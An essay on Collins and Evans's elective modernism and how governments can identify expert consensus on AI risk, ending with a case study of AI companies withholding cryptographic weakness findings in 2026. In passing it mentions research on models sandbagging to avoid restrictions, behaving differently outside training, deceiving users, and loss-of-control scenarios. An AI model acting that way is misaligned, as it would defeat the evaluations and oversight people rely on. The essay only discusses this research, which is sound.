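# Elective modernism and bodies that report the state of expert consensus on AI

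## Why someone must report what experts agree on

Elective modernism is a position in the sociology of science about how democracies should use experts. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, built it on a theory of expertise they first published in 2002. They argue that a society should choose to value science for its norms, whether or not anyone can show that science delivers truth or useful results. They also propose a body, called the Owls, to report how far experts on a disputed question agree. Their cases come from nuclear fallout, AIDS treatment and gravitational-wave physics, but governments now have the same difficulty judging how far experts agree about advanced AI.

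A government deciding which AI systems companies may release, and on what conditions, needs answers to technical questions that its officials mostly cannot work out themselves. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) synthesises the research on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it carries, but makes no specific policy recommendations. The 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park mandated the report, and over 100 experts guided it.

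Bengio and colleagues' account of expert opinion suggests that a minister would gain little from simply asking individual experts. Experts disagree, for example, about loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are plausible, while others consider them implausible. They differ over what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Officials are poorly equipped to judge this dispute. Bengio and colleagues note that some institutions struggle to build the technical capacity to engage with AI research at all, and that developers keep much of what they know about training data and internal tests private.

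An official in this position would do better to find out what the relevant experts agree on and where they disagree than to wait, or to pick the experts whose conclusions suit the minister. To do that, the official must know who the relevant experts are, and several decades of work in the sociology of science made that question harder to answer.

### Three waves of science studies

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) tell the history of their field as three waves and admit that they simplify "outrageously".

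During the first wave, in the 1950s and 1960s, social analysts took the success of science for granted and tried to explain it. A good scientific training was thought to entitle people to speak with authority in their own field and often in others, and nobody expected decisions about science and technology to be made other than from the top down. *Populism and Science* (Collins and Evans, 2019) calls nuclear power the icon of the period. Typical scholars of the period were Karl Popper, who sought the logic behind scientific discovery, and Robert Merton, who described the social norms under which science does well.

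Thomas Kuhn's work on scientific revolutions began the second wave, and from the early 1970s sociologists, including Collins, began to study scientific controversies closely. They found that experiments and theories do not settle disputes on their own. If one laboratory reports an effect and another fails to find it, the failure counts against the effect only if the second team did the experiment properly. Often the only test of that is whether the experiment gave the right result, and the laboratories disagree about what the right result is. Reputation, trust or occasionally politics has to settle the dispute. Collins and Evans cite Steven Shapin's study of nineteenth-century Edinburgh, where scientists examining the brain saw features that matched their own positions in local politics.

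These findings gave critics a strong argument against technocracy, because experts whose advice rests on social assumptions have a weaker claim to decide alone (Caudill 2020, *Expertise in Political Contexts*). Many scholars went on to call for democratising science and expertise generally.

Collins and Evans wanted to stop short of that. Their third wave accepts the second wave's findings about science but still looks for grounds to give specialists a special say. Their 2002 paper compares this to hammering a piton into an ice wall of relativism without bringing the wall down. They see no contradiction, because the two waves address different problems. Second-wave sociologists study how scientists come to agree, while the third wave concerns how anyone can use scientific knowledge to make decisions before scientists have fully agreed. Caudill notes that not all of their colleagues followed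 them.

### Legitimacy and extension

Collins and Evans organise the argument around two problems. The problem of legitimacy is that the public may refuse to accept the result when experts settle public questions among themselves. Second-wave scholars proposed including more people in these decisions, because people without scientific credentials sometimes have necessary knowledge.

The standard case is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl accident contaminated their hills. The farmers knew how their sheep grazed and how rainwater moved across the land, and they had decades of experience farming near the Windscale-Sellafield nuclear plant. This knowledge was relevant to limiting the contamination, but the government's scientists were reluctant to take the farmers' advice.

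Once farmers take part in technical decisions, it is unclear who should be left out. This question of how far participation should go is called the problem of extension. Collins and Evans think their colleagues had no answer to it, partly because those colleagues called people like the farmers "lay experts", which makes it sound as if anyone might be one. Collins and Evans see the farmers as a small group of specialists without certificates. A thought experiment separates this expertise from the farmers' stake in the outcome. If some London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers, the financiers would have owned the sheep and had the rights of owners, but the farmers would still have had the knowledge.

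The same reasoning sometimes calls for less public involvement. In July 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board drove a train at high speed into a flask of the type used to carry spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told television viewers that anyone who wasn't convinced by this never would be. Other experts noticed that the organisers had taken the wheels off the wagon carrying the flask and had laid no rails beyond the point of impact. Wheels or further rails might have made the collision worse. That December NASA and the US aviation regulator deliberately crashed an airliner whose fuel contained an additive meant to prevent fires. The plane burned spectacularly and newspapers declared the additive a failure, but specialists thought the fire was less severe than it looked and believed some passengers could have escaped. In both cases viewers thought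 the test had settled the question, but they lacked the knowledge to interpret what they saw.

Readers of a headline about an AI system's test score are in much the same position. Bengio and colleagues report that many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are meant to, for instance because a model can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions.

Timing makes all this worse. Collins and Evans argue that politics moves faster than scientific consensus forms. They also observe that researchers at the centre of a dispute hear every counter-argument and are slow to make up their minds, while scientists further out, who follow it through journals and conversation, become certain sooner. The public usually sees only the settled result. When a dispute becomes public early, people who expect textbook certainty see specialists arguing and changing their minds, and may conclude that the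 specialists know no more than anyone else.

AI probably fits this picture less well than the cases Collins and Evans had in mind. The Cumbrian hills stayed roughly as they were while people argued about them. But Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation takes years. Researchers may therefore reach agreement about a system that developers have already replaced.

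### From who is right to who is an expert

If officials must act before a dispute is settled, they cannot choose their advisers by checking who turned out to be right, yet many definitions of expertise would require them to. Collins (2018), in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*, objects to accounts on which experts hold more true and justified beliefs than other people. Experts often disagree, so on such a definition some of them must not be real experts. Nobody can tell which ones without first settling the dispute, and officials who could do that would not need advice.

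Collins instead defines an expert as someone who has been socialised into a specialist community. Most of what specialists know is tacit. They cannot write it down as rules, and newcomers learn it by spending a long time among people who already have it. Two physicists in the same specialty can therefore contradict each other, and one can be wrong, while both remain experts. Collins and Evans claim that this definition is more practical because, in the short term, people can always keep disputing what is true but find it harder to dispute who is an expert.

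Commentators on the 2002 paper objected that, on the second wave's own findings, experts, too, can be identified only in hindsight, once it is clear whose claims have won. Collins and Evans answer that this does not help people who must act now, and that politicians sort experts from non-experts in advance, with or without a theory for doing so. Their answer seems to show that governments need a criterion for identifying experts, but it leaves open whether membership of a community is a good one.

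### The kinds of expertise

Three kinds of expertise matter for advice on AI. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a specialist field and add to it. For example, a researcher has contributory expertise in AI evaluation if they design experiments to test whether a model scores low on purpose when a high score would bring restrictions, and can improve on earlier experiments of that type.

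Interactional expertise is fluency in the language of a specialist field without the ability to do its work. The idea comes partly from an argument about AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that computers could not be intelligent because they lack bodies. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman almost totally disabled from birth who spoke fluently about a world she had hardly been able to physically handle. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) concluded from this case that a person can come to understand a practice just by talking enough with people who do it.

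Collins, a sociologist who had studied gravitational-wave physicists since 1972, tested this on himself. A physicist in the field set technical questions, and Collins and a specialist answered them without looking anything up. When other specialists tried to guess which answers were whose, Collins did better than the specialist. In a second trial, where specialists marked the answers, he scored close to a panel of gravitational-wave physicists and clearly above physicists from other fields. Two trials with one unusually dedicated sociologist are weak evidence. The strongest version of the thesis is that no test of language alone could tell the two kinds of expert apart, and Collins and Evans themselves call it a bold conjecture.

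In AI, a policy analyst who has never trained or tested a model might still have interactional expertise, if she has spent years among the people who test models and can argue with them about the flaws in a test. An official who has only read a good summary would not. Collins and Evans warn against an "interactional expertise lite" that people claim in order to give their opinions authority, without showing how they acquired it. The line between interactional and contributory expertise is also blurry. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) concede that they cannot say which side peer reviewers belong on, because reviewers mostly talk about research but plainly contribute to it.

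Meta-expertise is the ability to judge experts and their claims. Everyone has some, since everyone sizes up strangers, but Collins and colleagues consider everyday judgements of an expert's demeanour too unreliable to count in a technical argument. Judgements based on local knowledge can be more reliable. People living near Sellafield, for example, distrusted official reassurances because they knew the plant had been less than open with them before. An official who discounts an AI company's assurance because they have seen it hold back an unfavourable test result uses the same kind of meta-expertise.

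Citizens also have a more useful skill: they can recognize when mainstream scientists have settled a question. Collins and Evans give the example of cold fusion. Most reasonably informed people know that scientists tested it and rejected it, although Martin Fleischmann, who co-founded the field and continued to believe in it, understood the science far better than they did. But this skill works only where specialists have reached a verdict and the public has heard about it. Specialists have not reached a verdict on loss of control, and a citizen or minister who consults the media will find eminent people on both sides. Working out the state of expert opinion, including any narrower points on which the two sides agree, takes someone who can follow the technical argument and also knows how scientists come to agree.

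### The core set

Someone reporting what experts agree on would start with what Collins and Evans call the core set, the scientists whose experiments or theories bear directly on the disputed question. It is often small, perhaps a dozen people or half a dozen groups. They argue that scientists outside it have no more authority on the question than other citizens, whatever their qualifications. For example, one question in AI research is whether a model can comply with its training objectives during training and then behave differently elsewhere. The core set for that question is the people who run experiments on it or work on the theory behind them, which excludes an engineer celebrated for building image generators.

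*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that they fell into two groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Many did not know specific concepts from AI safety research, and those least concerned about AI risk were the least familiar with them. So a poll of "AI experts" includes people who, by Collins and Evans's standard, are outsiders to the question.

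The worried group's being better informed does not show that it is right. People who find the danger far-fetched have little reason to learn the vocabulary of AI safety or make a career of studying it, so a core set chosen by familiarity with the field may lean towards concern before anyone runs an experiment. Collins and Evans recognise that membership of a core set is disputed, and that scientists in a dispute try to define their opponents out of it. A further complication with AI is that some of the people closest to the evidence work for the companies that governments would regulate.

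There may also be no single core set to find. A reviewer of Collins and Evans's *Rethinking Expertise* objected in American Scientist that their scheme makes sense when one specialty is unquestionably relevant to a problem, but applies less well when many specialties and mediators contend with one another. AI risk looks like the second kind of case. Judging whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon takes microbiologists as well as machine-learning researchers, and economists are needed to help forecast how fast companies will hand critical work to AI systems. The idea of a core set can still be used, since one can break a broad question into narrower ones and look for the specialists on each. But somebody has to choose the narrower questions, and that choice will affect whose agreement gets reported.

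A government also cannot use socialisation into a community to decide which communities to consult. Astrologers master a difficult skill over many years and can recognise it in one another, and Collins and Evans accept that astrology is an expertise in their sense. In 2002 they could say only that an astrologer's skill is not continuous with that of any core set in science, and they described their remarks as "groping". By 2019 they instead favoured, as a moral choice, communities that try to live by the norms of science.

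## Elective modernism: valuing science as a moral choice

The moral argument for consulting astronomers and not astrologers comes from Collins and Evans's *Why Democracies Need Science* (2017). It has roughly four steps:

1. Certain aspirations make science the activity it is, even though scientists often fall short of them.
2. These aspirations are good in themselves, whether or not they lead to truth or to useful technology.
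3. They overlap with norms that democracies need.
4. A democracy should therefore give more weight, on technical matters, to the opinions of people who try to live by them.

Under elective modernism, experts only give advice, and politicians may overrule even a strong consensus if they do so openly. This conclusion is fairly modest. Critics have mostly criticized the much bolder claim that the aspirations of science would be worth choosing even if science didn't work.

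### What scientists aspire to

Four of the aspirations come from Robert Merton, who wrote about them during the Second World War, when the Nazi government had taken control of German science. Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described them as norms that scientists feel they must follow:

- Universalism. Scientists judge a claim by impersonal standards, such as whether it fits the observations, and ignore the nationality, race or religion of the person making it.
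- Communism, in the sense of common ownership. Findings belong to the whole community. Discoverers get the credit but no right to control their discoveries, and they have a duty to publish.
- Disinterestedness. Scientists don't let their own interests shape what they report.
- Organised scepticism. Scientists suspend judgement until they have examined the evidence, and they examine beliefs that powerful institutions would prefer them to leave alone.

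Merton thought fraud was rare in science because other experts could check the results, not because scientists were unusually virtuous. These checks usually made honesty the sensible policy even for a scientist who cared only about reputation.

Collins and Evans add several more, which Caudill lists. Scientists should be honest, express themselves clearly, value expertise and aim for findings that apply generally. They should be willing to disagree with a majority on the strength of their own observations, but they should not break lightly with existing knowledge, and should accept that any of it may need revising. They should also try to corroborate claims and work out how those claims could prove false.

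Many scientists often don't act on these values. *Merton Redux*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that sociologists who studied laboratories found researchers protecting their own ideas and keeping quiet about their findings, and that many scholars came to see Merton's norms as misplaced idealism. Collins and Evans accept the observations but don't draw that conclusion. They return to Shapin's study of Edinburgh, where local politics helped to defeat phrenology, the theory that the shape of a skull reveals character. Almost nobody thinks local politics *ought* to have settled the matter. People who react that way still aspire to a science free of outside politics, even if the Edinburgh scientists failed to live up to it. Collins and Evans compare this ideal to perfect justice, which no court achieves either.

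This seems right but incomplete, because many people outside mainstream science share these aspirations. Collins and Evans concede that many fringe scientists are real experts and mostly keep to every norm on the list, so separating them from the mainstream requires a different test. The two find that fringe scientists value originality so far above working within a shared framework that even their specialist meetings have little coherence.

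In *Symmetry, Forced Asymmetry, Direct Apprehension and Elective Modernism*, Collins (2014) professes love for parapsychologists, for people who believe they have refuted relativity, and for the scientists who thought anti-retroviral drugs were poisonous, so long as they seek the truth with integrity. But Collins would not let any of them guide policy. Collins says the best policy judgements come from "the wisest people", but admits that this phrase "begs a load of questions". One of these is how to find the wisest people without already knowing who is right. Two groups can follow the norms equally well and still contradict each other, so a government can use the norms to decide whom to listen to, but not how much each group's opinion should count.

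The statistician Cosma Shalizi complains in a review of the book that Collins and Evans never explain how they arrived at their list of norms, or what they would say to someone with a different one (Shalizi, in *Common Sense Keeps Breaking Through*). This matters because the list contains no norm about preventing harm. A researcher who thinks scientists should keep dangerous findings to themselves has a different list, and Collins and Evans give that researcher no obvious reason to change it.

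### Good in themselves

Merton derived the norms of science from a goal, the extension of reliable knowledge, but he added that they bind scientists because scientists believe them to be "right and good". Collins and Evans read him as justifying the norms by the results science produces, so they are only partly fair when they present their own defence as a break with his. They do drop the goal, and they claim that the norms are good in what Collins calls a morally absolute sense, not just that scientists believe they are.

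They defend this by saying it is self-evident that people who make claims about the world should look for ways those claims could be wrong, be honest, and set self-interest aside. For anyone who wants more argument, they suggest imagining a society with the opposite aspirations, like the one in Orwell's *1984* with its Ministry of Truth. They think anyone can see that it would be a dystopia.

Collins and Evans give up the obvious defence of science, that it works, for two main reasons. The first is that governments need advice before disputes are settled. Collins believes that most scientists turn out to be wrong, so a defence that covered only the successful ones would cover few people, and governments would learn who they were too late. The second is political. If citizens value scientists for delivering the truth, they may ask why scientists should not simply make the decisions, and Collins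 and Evans want to avoid that kind of technocracy as much as they want to avoid populism.

The appeal to dystopia does little to support Collins and Evans's position. A society that prized dishonesty and arbitrary authority would be horrible, but hardly anyone proposes one. Someone who would give up a little openness for more safety, or choose advisers purely by their past accuracy, is not moving towards such a society. Collins and Evans also need an argument against these milder alternatives, and comparing the norms with their opposites does not provide one.

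Bushanska, another reviewer of the book, worries that the common sense to which Collins and Evans appeal may itself be a product of science. Collins and Evans accept that the people who produce knowledge also help to produce a society's institutions, norms and common sense. People brought up in a scientific society find scientific values self-evident, which tells us little about whether those values are good. The practices behind that common sense may also carry old inequalities of power. Merton's history gives Bushanska some support. Three centuries before Merton wrote, natural philosophers could not take the value of science for granted, and they defended it as a way to make money and to glorify God.

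Collins and Evans have a partial reply. They never promised a proof that would convince someone who shares none of their values. They say that a person who prefers prophecy to observation should at least state that preference openly, and that after this there is only a choice to make. A value can also have a social origin and still be a good one; opposition to slavery is an example. But they weaken their reply when they write, in a passage Bushanska quotes, that if the alternatives to science don't strike you as abhorrent, "there is something wrong with you". That comes close to ruling out the discussion people would need to make a real choice, and it is hard to reconcile with the norm of organised scepticism.

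### Why ask scientists who may be no more likely to be right

Shalizi's main objection is that people could make the same appeal for any source of opinion they revered. Collins and Evans ask how anyone could prefer the views of people who haven't looked at a thing to the views of people who have. A pious Roman could likewise ask how anyone could prefer the views of people who ignore the oracles. Shalizi thinks observation is better than consulting entrails because it is far more reliable, and that Collins and Evans miss this because they treat any defence based on reliability as a claim that observation is always right.

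They at least apply their view consistently. Their book argues at length that governments should keep consulting macroeconomic forecasters, despite the forecasters' dismal record. Shalizi answers that if nobody can forecast the economy, governments might do better to design policies that don't depend on forecasts.

An official could reasonably ask what the point of scientific advice is if the advisers are no more likely than anyone else to be right. Collins and Evans say that producing knowledge on which a whole society relies is a serious responsibility that demands the utmost integrity, and that people meet that demand by following scientific values. They add that independent experts, like independent judges, make it harder for a government to do whatever it likes.

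The comparison with judges supports elective modernism up to a point. People value a fair trial partly because the accused deserves one whatever the verdict. But they would soon lose patience with courts whose verdicts were no more accurate than coin tosses, however honest the judges. Similarly, a minister who asks whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen would have little use for an honest answer that was no more accurate than a guess.

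Collins and Evans don't entirely avoid appealing to reliability. They write that "better decisions" will follow if a society gives more weight to people who follow the norms. The claim is close to a tautology if "better" means only that people made the decisions with more integrity, but it relies on results if "better" means that the decisions turn out better. They also hold that scientists cannot do good work unless they believe they can find the truth, and so must ignore what sociologists say about them. Shalizi thinks this comes close to doublethink. It is at least odd to ask a society to value science while setting aside the belief that, according to Collins and Evans, keeps scientists honest.

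Elective modernists would probably do better to claim only that people who look for their own mistakes are somewhat more likely to find them, which doesn't guarantee that they are right in a particular dispute. Shalizi could accept that claim, and the moral argument would still matter where there is no track record to consult. Loss of control over AI is such a case, because nobody can rank the worried and the unworried experts by how often they have been right about catastrophes that haven't happened. But an official can already find out which of them follow norms such as saying what would change their minds and publishing results that hurt their own side.

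### What science gives a democracy

Scientific and democratic norms overlap most clearly in universalism. Merton observed that democracies, too, are supposed to judge people by ability, not birth or rank. Both also value honesty and disinterestedness, as when citizens expect a newly elected leader to give up business interests. Collins and Evans hope that scientists who live up to these norms can set an example in public debate.

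Collins and Evans also want scientists to act as a check on government. After President Trump's inauguration in 2017, officials claimed that it had drawn a larger crowd than President Obama's. Experts in reading such photographs agreed that it hadn't, and a presidential counsellor described the official version as an "alternative fact". Collins and Evans think the officials were trying to take the authority to settle such questions away from people who know how to read photographs, rather than just being foolish. Issues in Science and Technology gives a more recent example from the US National Institutes of Health, where staff objected when the administration cancelled peer-reviewed grants because they contained terms related to race, gender or sexual orientation.

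Shalizi doubts that science and democracy belong together so neatly. An undemocratic government could also use scientific advice well, and a democratic public can persecute people who ask awkward questions, as Athens did with Socrates. Merton named Louis XIV and Peter the Great among the kings who had been generous patrons of science. But these examples mostly count against the claim that science needs democracy. Collins and Evans argue chiefly for the converse, that democracy needs science, which an autocrat's good use of scientific advice doesn't refute.

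A harder problem is that scientific and democratic norms only partly overlap. Scientists give more weight to people who know more, while elections count every vote equally. This is one reason Collins and Evans want to keep scientific and democratic values apart when a decision involves both. And experts can act as a check only if they are independent of what they check, just as a judge who owned shares in the defendant's company would have to step aside.

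### Researchers inside AI companies

Many of the people who know most about advanced AI own such shares, or draw a salary from the companies that governments want to check. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Both companies had to persuade investors that their businesses were growing fast while assuring governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. Bengio and colleagues found that developers keep much of their knowledge about training data and internal tests private, which makes those assurances harder to check.

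Merton thought that common ownership of scientific findings was incompatible with treating technology as private property, and he cited an American court ruling that an inventor may keep an invention from the public altogether. His account of disinterestedness is even more useful here, because it doesn't require anyone to guess at motives. He argued that scientists stay honest because they answer to other experts, while doctors and lawyers have more room to exploit ignorance because their clients can't judge the work. Even if all its researchers are sincere, an AI company that briefs ministers or investors on its unpublished tests is closer to the lawyer's position than to the scientist's.

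This suggests that officials should ask whether someone is acting scientifically in making a particular claim, rather than sort people or employers into scientific and unscientific. Suppose a company researcher publishes a test for deceptive behaviour, along with the code and the results that embarrassed her employer. She is acting scientifically, even if she owns shares in the company. If the same researcher signs a statement that internal tests found the next model safe and gives no details, she isn't acting scientifically in making that claim. Many cases will fall in between. A company might publish a test that outsiders can repeat on its model but keep the training data secret, so that they can confirm the result but can't work out what caused it.

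People who are not scientists can also meet the criterion. Collins and Evans say the special weight need not go to the scientific profession, since other groups may also act scientifically, and they ask scientists to be attentive to concerns from outside their field. If a teacher kept careful records of how a tutoring system misled her pupils, looked for innocent explanations, and shared the records so others could check them, she would have a good claim to be heard, and perhaps a better one than a famous engineer who only offered an opinion.

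Collins and Evans also want scientists to be wary when politicians justify science as a source of competitive advantage, and they give biological start-ups as an example. A society that supports research because it makes money will presumably expect researchers to give up scientific norms when those norms cost money. AI companies are more exposed to this pressure than most university departments, because publishing a serious flaw in a model can hurt sales.

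But it isn't always easy to say which disclosures are against a company's interest. Axios reported that OpenAI described its Astra model as having reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and would at first limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers. The limit delayed some sales, so an official might take the disclosure as a sign of candour. OpenAI was also telling investors that the model was very powerful. An official would learn more by checking whether independent testers had enough access to confirm the claim.

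Ignoring company researchers would be a mistake, since they often have contributory expertise that nobody outside can match. Officials can listen to them and still give less weight to claims that no outsider has been able to test. Collins and Evans require institutions to enact scientific values as well as endorse them. Any company can say on its website that it values honesty and openness, and in AI research such statements are much easier to find than institutions that act on them.

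### The cryptography findings of 2026

Sometimes, though, researchers have a good reason to keep a finding secret. In 2026 AI systems found several weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. The companies behind these systems published some of the findings and withheld others.

In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November, Anthropic published papers on a theoretical attack against two post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) reported that the attack weakened the underlying mathematics only slightly. Independent cryptographers could study the result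 and judged the attack impractical.

On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) said that AI companies had privately disclosed the next findings, and warned that these affected cryptography now in use. A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not name the algorithms, and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

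On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI identified themselves in a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the US government. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the post-quantum standards did not share the weaknesses. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

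The norm they most clearly broke is common ownership. Merton called secrecy the antithesis of that norm and said that scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when it serves no ulterior motive. The companies withheld their methods for safety, since an attacker could use them before operators replaced the vulnerable algorithms. The statement has enough information for operators to start moving to the post-quantum standards, but almost nothing that a cryptographer could check.

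Organised scepticism suffered as a result. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) explains how experts check attacks like those of July. When an attack breaks a scheme completely and runs in a few hours, the researchers can share the code so that anyone can confirm that it recovers secret keys. An attack that only speeds up code-breaking is harder to check. A computer-checked proof can help, but human experts often still have to check that the theorem states the right thing. Without the methods, outsiders can neither run the code nor check the theorem. The companies could have recovered the key to a public challenge without showing how, but this works only if the attack is practical to run, and it would reveal which algorithm was weak.

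There is little reason to doubt that the weaknesses are real. Two rival companies reported them, and Whitehouse vouched for the discovery behind the NSA's warning, which the companies say referred to their findings. But this evidence is testimony, and it has gaps. The companies did not say whether they had found the same weaknesses, so outsiders can't tell whether one team's work confirms the other's. Whitehouse's agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not say how the agency had confirmed it. The agency also had an interest in the finding. It had been pressing organisations to move their most important systems to post-quantum cryptography by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse used the discovery to argue that its deadlines were not optional.

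The secrecy also strained universalism, the norm that scientists should not judge a claim by who makes it. Outsiders can't test this claim, so they have to judge it by its source. Access also depended partly on nationality. The American government learned first and passed the news to its British partner, while a cryptographer in Brazil had to wait for the newspapers. Merton described how international conflict pulls scientists between universalism and loyalty to their country, and the companies had some of that conflict in mind when they noted that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

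It is hardest to say whether they were disinterested. Anthropic had sold shares to the public only on 19 November (Ben-Sasson, *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, 2026), and the news that its unreleased models could find such weaknesses also advertised them. Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, welcomed the companies' cooperation as essential to American "commercial leadership" as well as to national security (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026). That is very close to the justification that Collins and Evans warn scientists about. But Anthropic published its attacks in July and November, when no system in use was at risk, and withheld its methods in December, when some were. Concern for safety explains that difference better than the wish to sell shares, which was a motive throughout.

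As far as outsiders can tell, the companies kept to the norm of honesty, since they were open about what they were withholding. They did less well on clarity. Caputo and colleagues report that after the week's earlier warnings, even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the threat was, and the joint statement was partly an attempt to clear this up.

In defending their work, the companies wrote that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser 2026), which they cited, makes a similar case for stress-testing. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who holds a chair at MIT, also co-founded a company, Duality Technologies, so commercial ties are not confined to the AI laboratories. The principle is sound, but it also applies to claims about weaknesses, and other cryptographers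 haven't had the chance to attack this claim.

Elective modernism doesn't settle whether the companies were right to withhold the methods. Collins and Evans forbid scientists to argue from consequences when deciding what is true, but the companies argued from consequences only about who should see a finding. The list of aspirations has no norm about harm, so the companies' reason for withholding the methods has to come from outside science and is for citizens and governments to weigh. The companies consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when, but the algorithms presumably protect people in many countries that had no say.

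On a sensible reading, Collins and Evans would let researchers delay publication for a reason like this, but would treat the finding as less well tested until it is published. The companies have not said whether or when they will publish. Some of the danger will remain even after operators replace the weak algorithms, because an attacker may have stored old encrypted messages to read later. But the case for secrecy will weaken as those messages age, and if the methods are still secret in ten years, it will be harder to believe that safety is the reason.

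## The technical phase and the political phase of a decision

Collins and Evans divide public decisions that involve science into a technical phase and a political phase, and they argue that the final decision should be made in the political phase. Whether the attacks that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 work is a question for the technical phase, and cryptographers are the right people to judge it. They have no special right to decide whether the methods should stay secret, because that question belongs to the political phase.

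### Two sets of norms

*SAGE advice and political decision-making* (Evans, 2021) defines the technical phase as the settings and moments in which people should act scientifically, and the political phase as those in which they should act by democratic principles. One can tell them apart by asking what people are trying to achieve and which methods their peers would accept. A legislator may trade a vote on a pesticide for a vote on a road, but a toxicologist who traded a finding on the same pesticide for a colleague's support would be guilty of misconduct. The political phase is open to every citizen, while the technical phase is open to anyone with relevant expertise, including people without formal qualifications, such as the Cumbrian sheep farmers.

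Evans says that the technical and political phases usually run in parallel and respond to each other, although the word "phase" suggests a sequence and even sympathetic readers describe one. In Caudill's summary, experts give their advice and the political phase "then follows". Weinel (2010), in *Technological Decision-Making Under Scientific Uncertainty*, a doctoral thesis that Collins and Evans supervised, describes the relationship as circular. People in the political phase choose the questions, the research priorities and the standards to which they will hold the experts. The experts report what they know, what they dispute and what is possible. If their answers show that the question was a poor one, citizens and politicians have to write a better one.

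Some decisions need no technical phase. Weinel imagines a country where everyone opposes a new nuclear power station because they prefer small, local sources of energy. Nobody there needs to find out whether the station would be safe.

The technical phase is meant to involve values. Its experts should follow the values that elective modernism asks a society to choose, such as honesty and disinterestedness, and they must judge when they have enough evidence to call something known. Collins and Evans therefore contrast scientific values with democratic values, rather than facts with values.

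The same person can work in both phases. Many regulatory agencies commission research, weigh the evidence and write the rules, often with the same staff, and critics cite them to argue that nobody can separate science from politics. Evans replies that the same people can follow different norms at different times. An official might spend the morning checking whether a company's safety tests were sound, when she should ignore what voters want to hear, and the afternoon helping to decide how much risk the public should bear, when she should take it into account. This is hard to do in practice, because an official who has to defend a ban in the afternoon may slightly overrate the evidence of harm that morning.

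### Politics inside science, and the rules for each side

Collins and Evans distinguish two kinds of politics in science. Intrinsic politics is the part that reputation and trust play in closing disputes, and they tolerate it as long as experts are trying to settle their differences by observation and theory. Politics becomes extrinsic when experts argue for a conclusion because of its consequences. For example, a toxicologist who plays down evidence against a pesticide because a ban would ruin farmers has stopped acting scientifically, even if the farmers deserve sympathy. Collins and Evans admit that science will never be wholly independent of extrinsic politics, but they think scientists should aim for that independence.

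Caudill points out that scientists also disagree about how much evidence of a risk a government should have before it acts, and that neither observation nor theory can settle this. (Philosophers call the underlying problem inductive risk.) On Collins and Evans's definitions, this dispute must belong to the political phase even if everyone taking part is a scientist, so officials can't tell which phase they are in by checking whether the participants are scientists.

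Advisers must not exaggerate the certainty or importance of their findings to steer the decision. Politicians must not press advisers for firm conclusions that the evidence can't support, or present a political choice as a technical necessity. Collins and Evans require politicians to be open when they overrule a consensus, and apply a similar rule where experts disagree. For example, a finance minister who gambles on a contested economic theory should admit that there is an alternative, and not pretend that its supporters aren't real economists.

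### The minimal default position

Weinel noticed that these rules left out how politicians should treat expert advice. If they can ignore it, there seems little point in going to such trouble to identify the right experts, but if they must follow it, the result is technocracy.

Under Weinel's "minimal default position", when experts agree on an answer and are sufficiently certain of it, politicians keep all of their policy options but lose some of the reasons they could have given for them. Suppose experts, perhaps including farm workers, are fairly certain that a pesticide is safe. The government may still ban it because it wants all farming to be organic. It may not justify the ban by saying that experts think the pesticide is dangerous or are undecided.

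This requires a way to decide how certain the experts must be. Weinel wants people in the political phase to choose a scale of certainty, and a cut-off point on it, before the experts report. A government that chose the cut-off afterwards could always set it just above the level of certainty the experts had reported. If the experts fall short of the cut-off, neither side may claim their support. For example, if experts lean one way on the safety of a genetically modified crop but aren't certain enough, a government may not approve the crop on the ground that it is safe, or ban it on the ground that it is unsafe. Presumably it may still say that nobody knows whether the crop is safe, and that it would rather not take the risk.

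Weinel compares the minimal default position with its rivals by what politicians can do under each. Under this position, they can choose a policy that goes against the experts, but they cannot contradict the experts when justifying it. In a technocracy they can do neither. Under what Weinel calls technological populism, where nobody's technical judgement counts for more than anyone else's, nothing would stop them from doing both.

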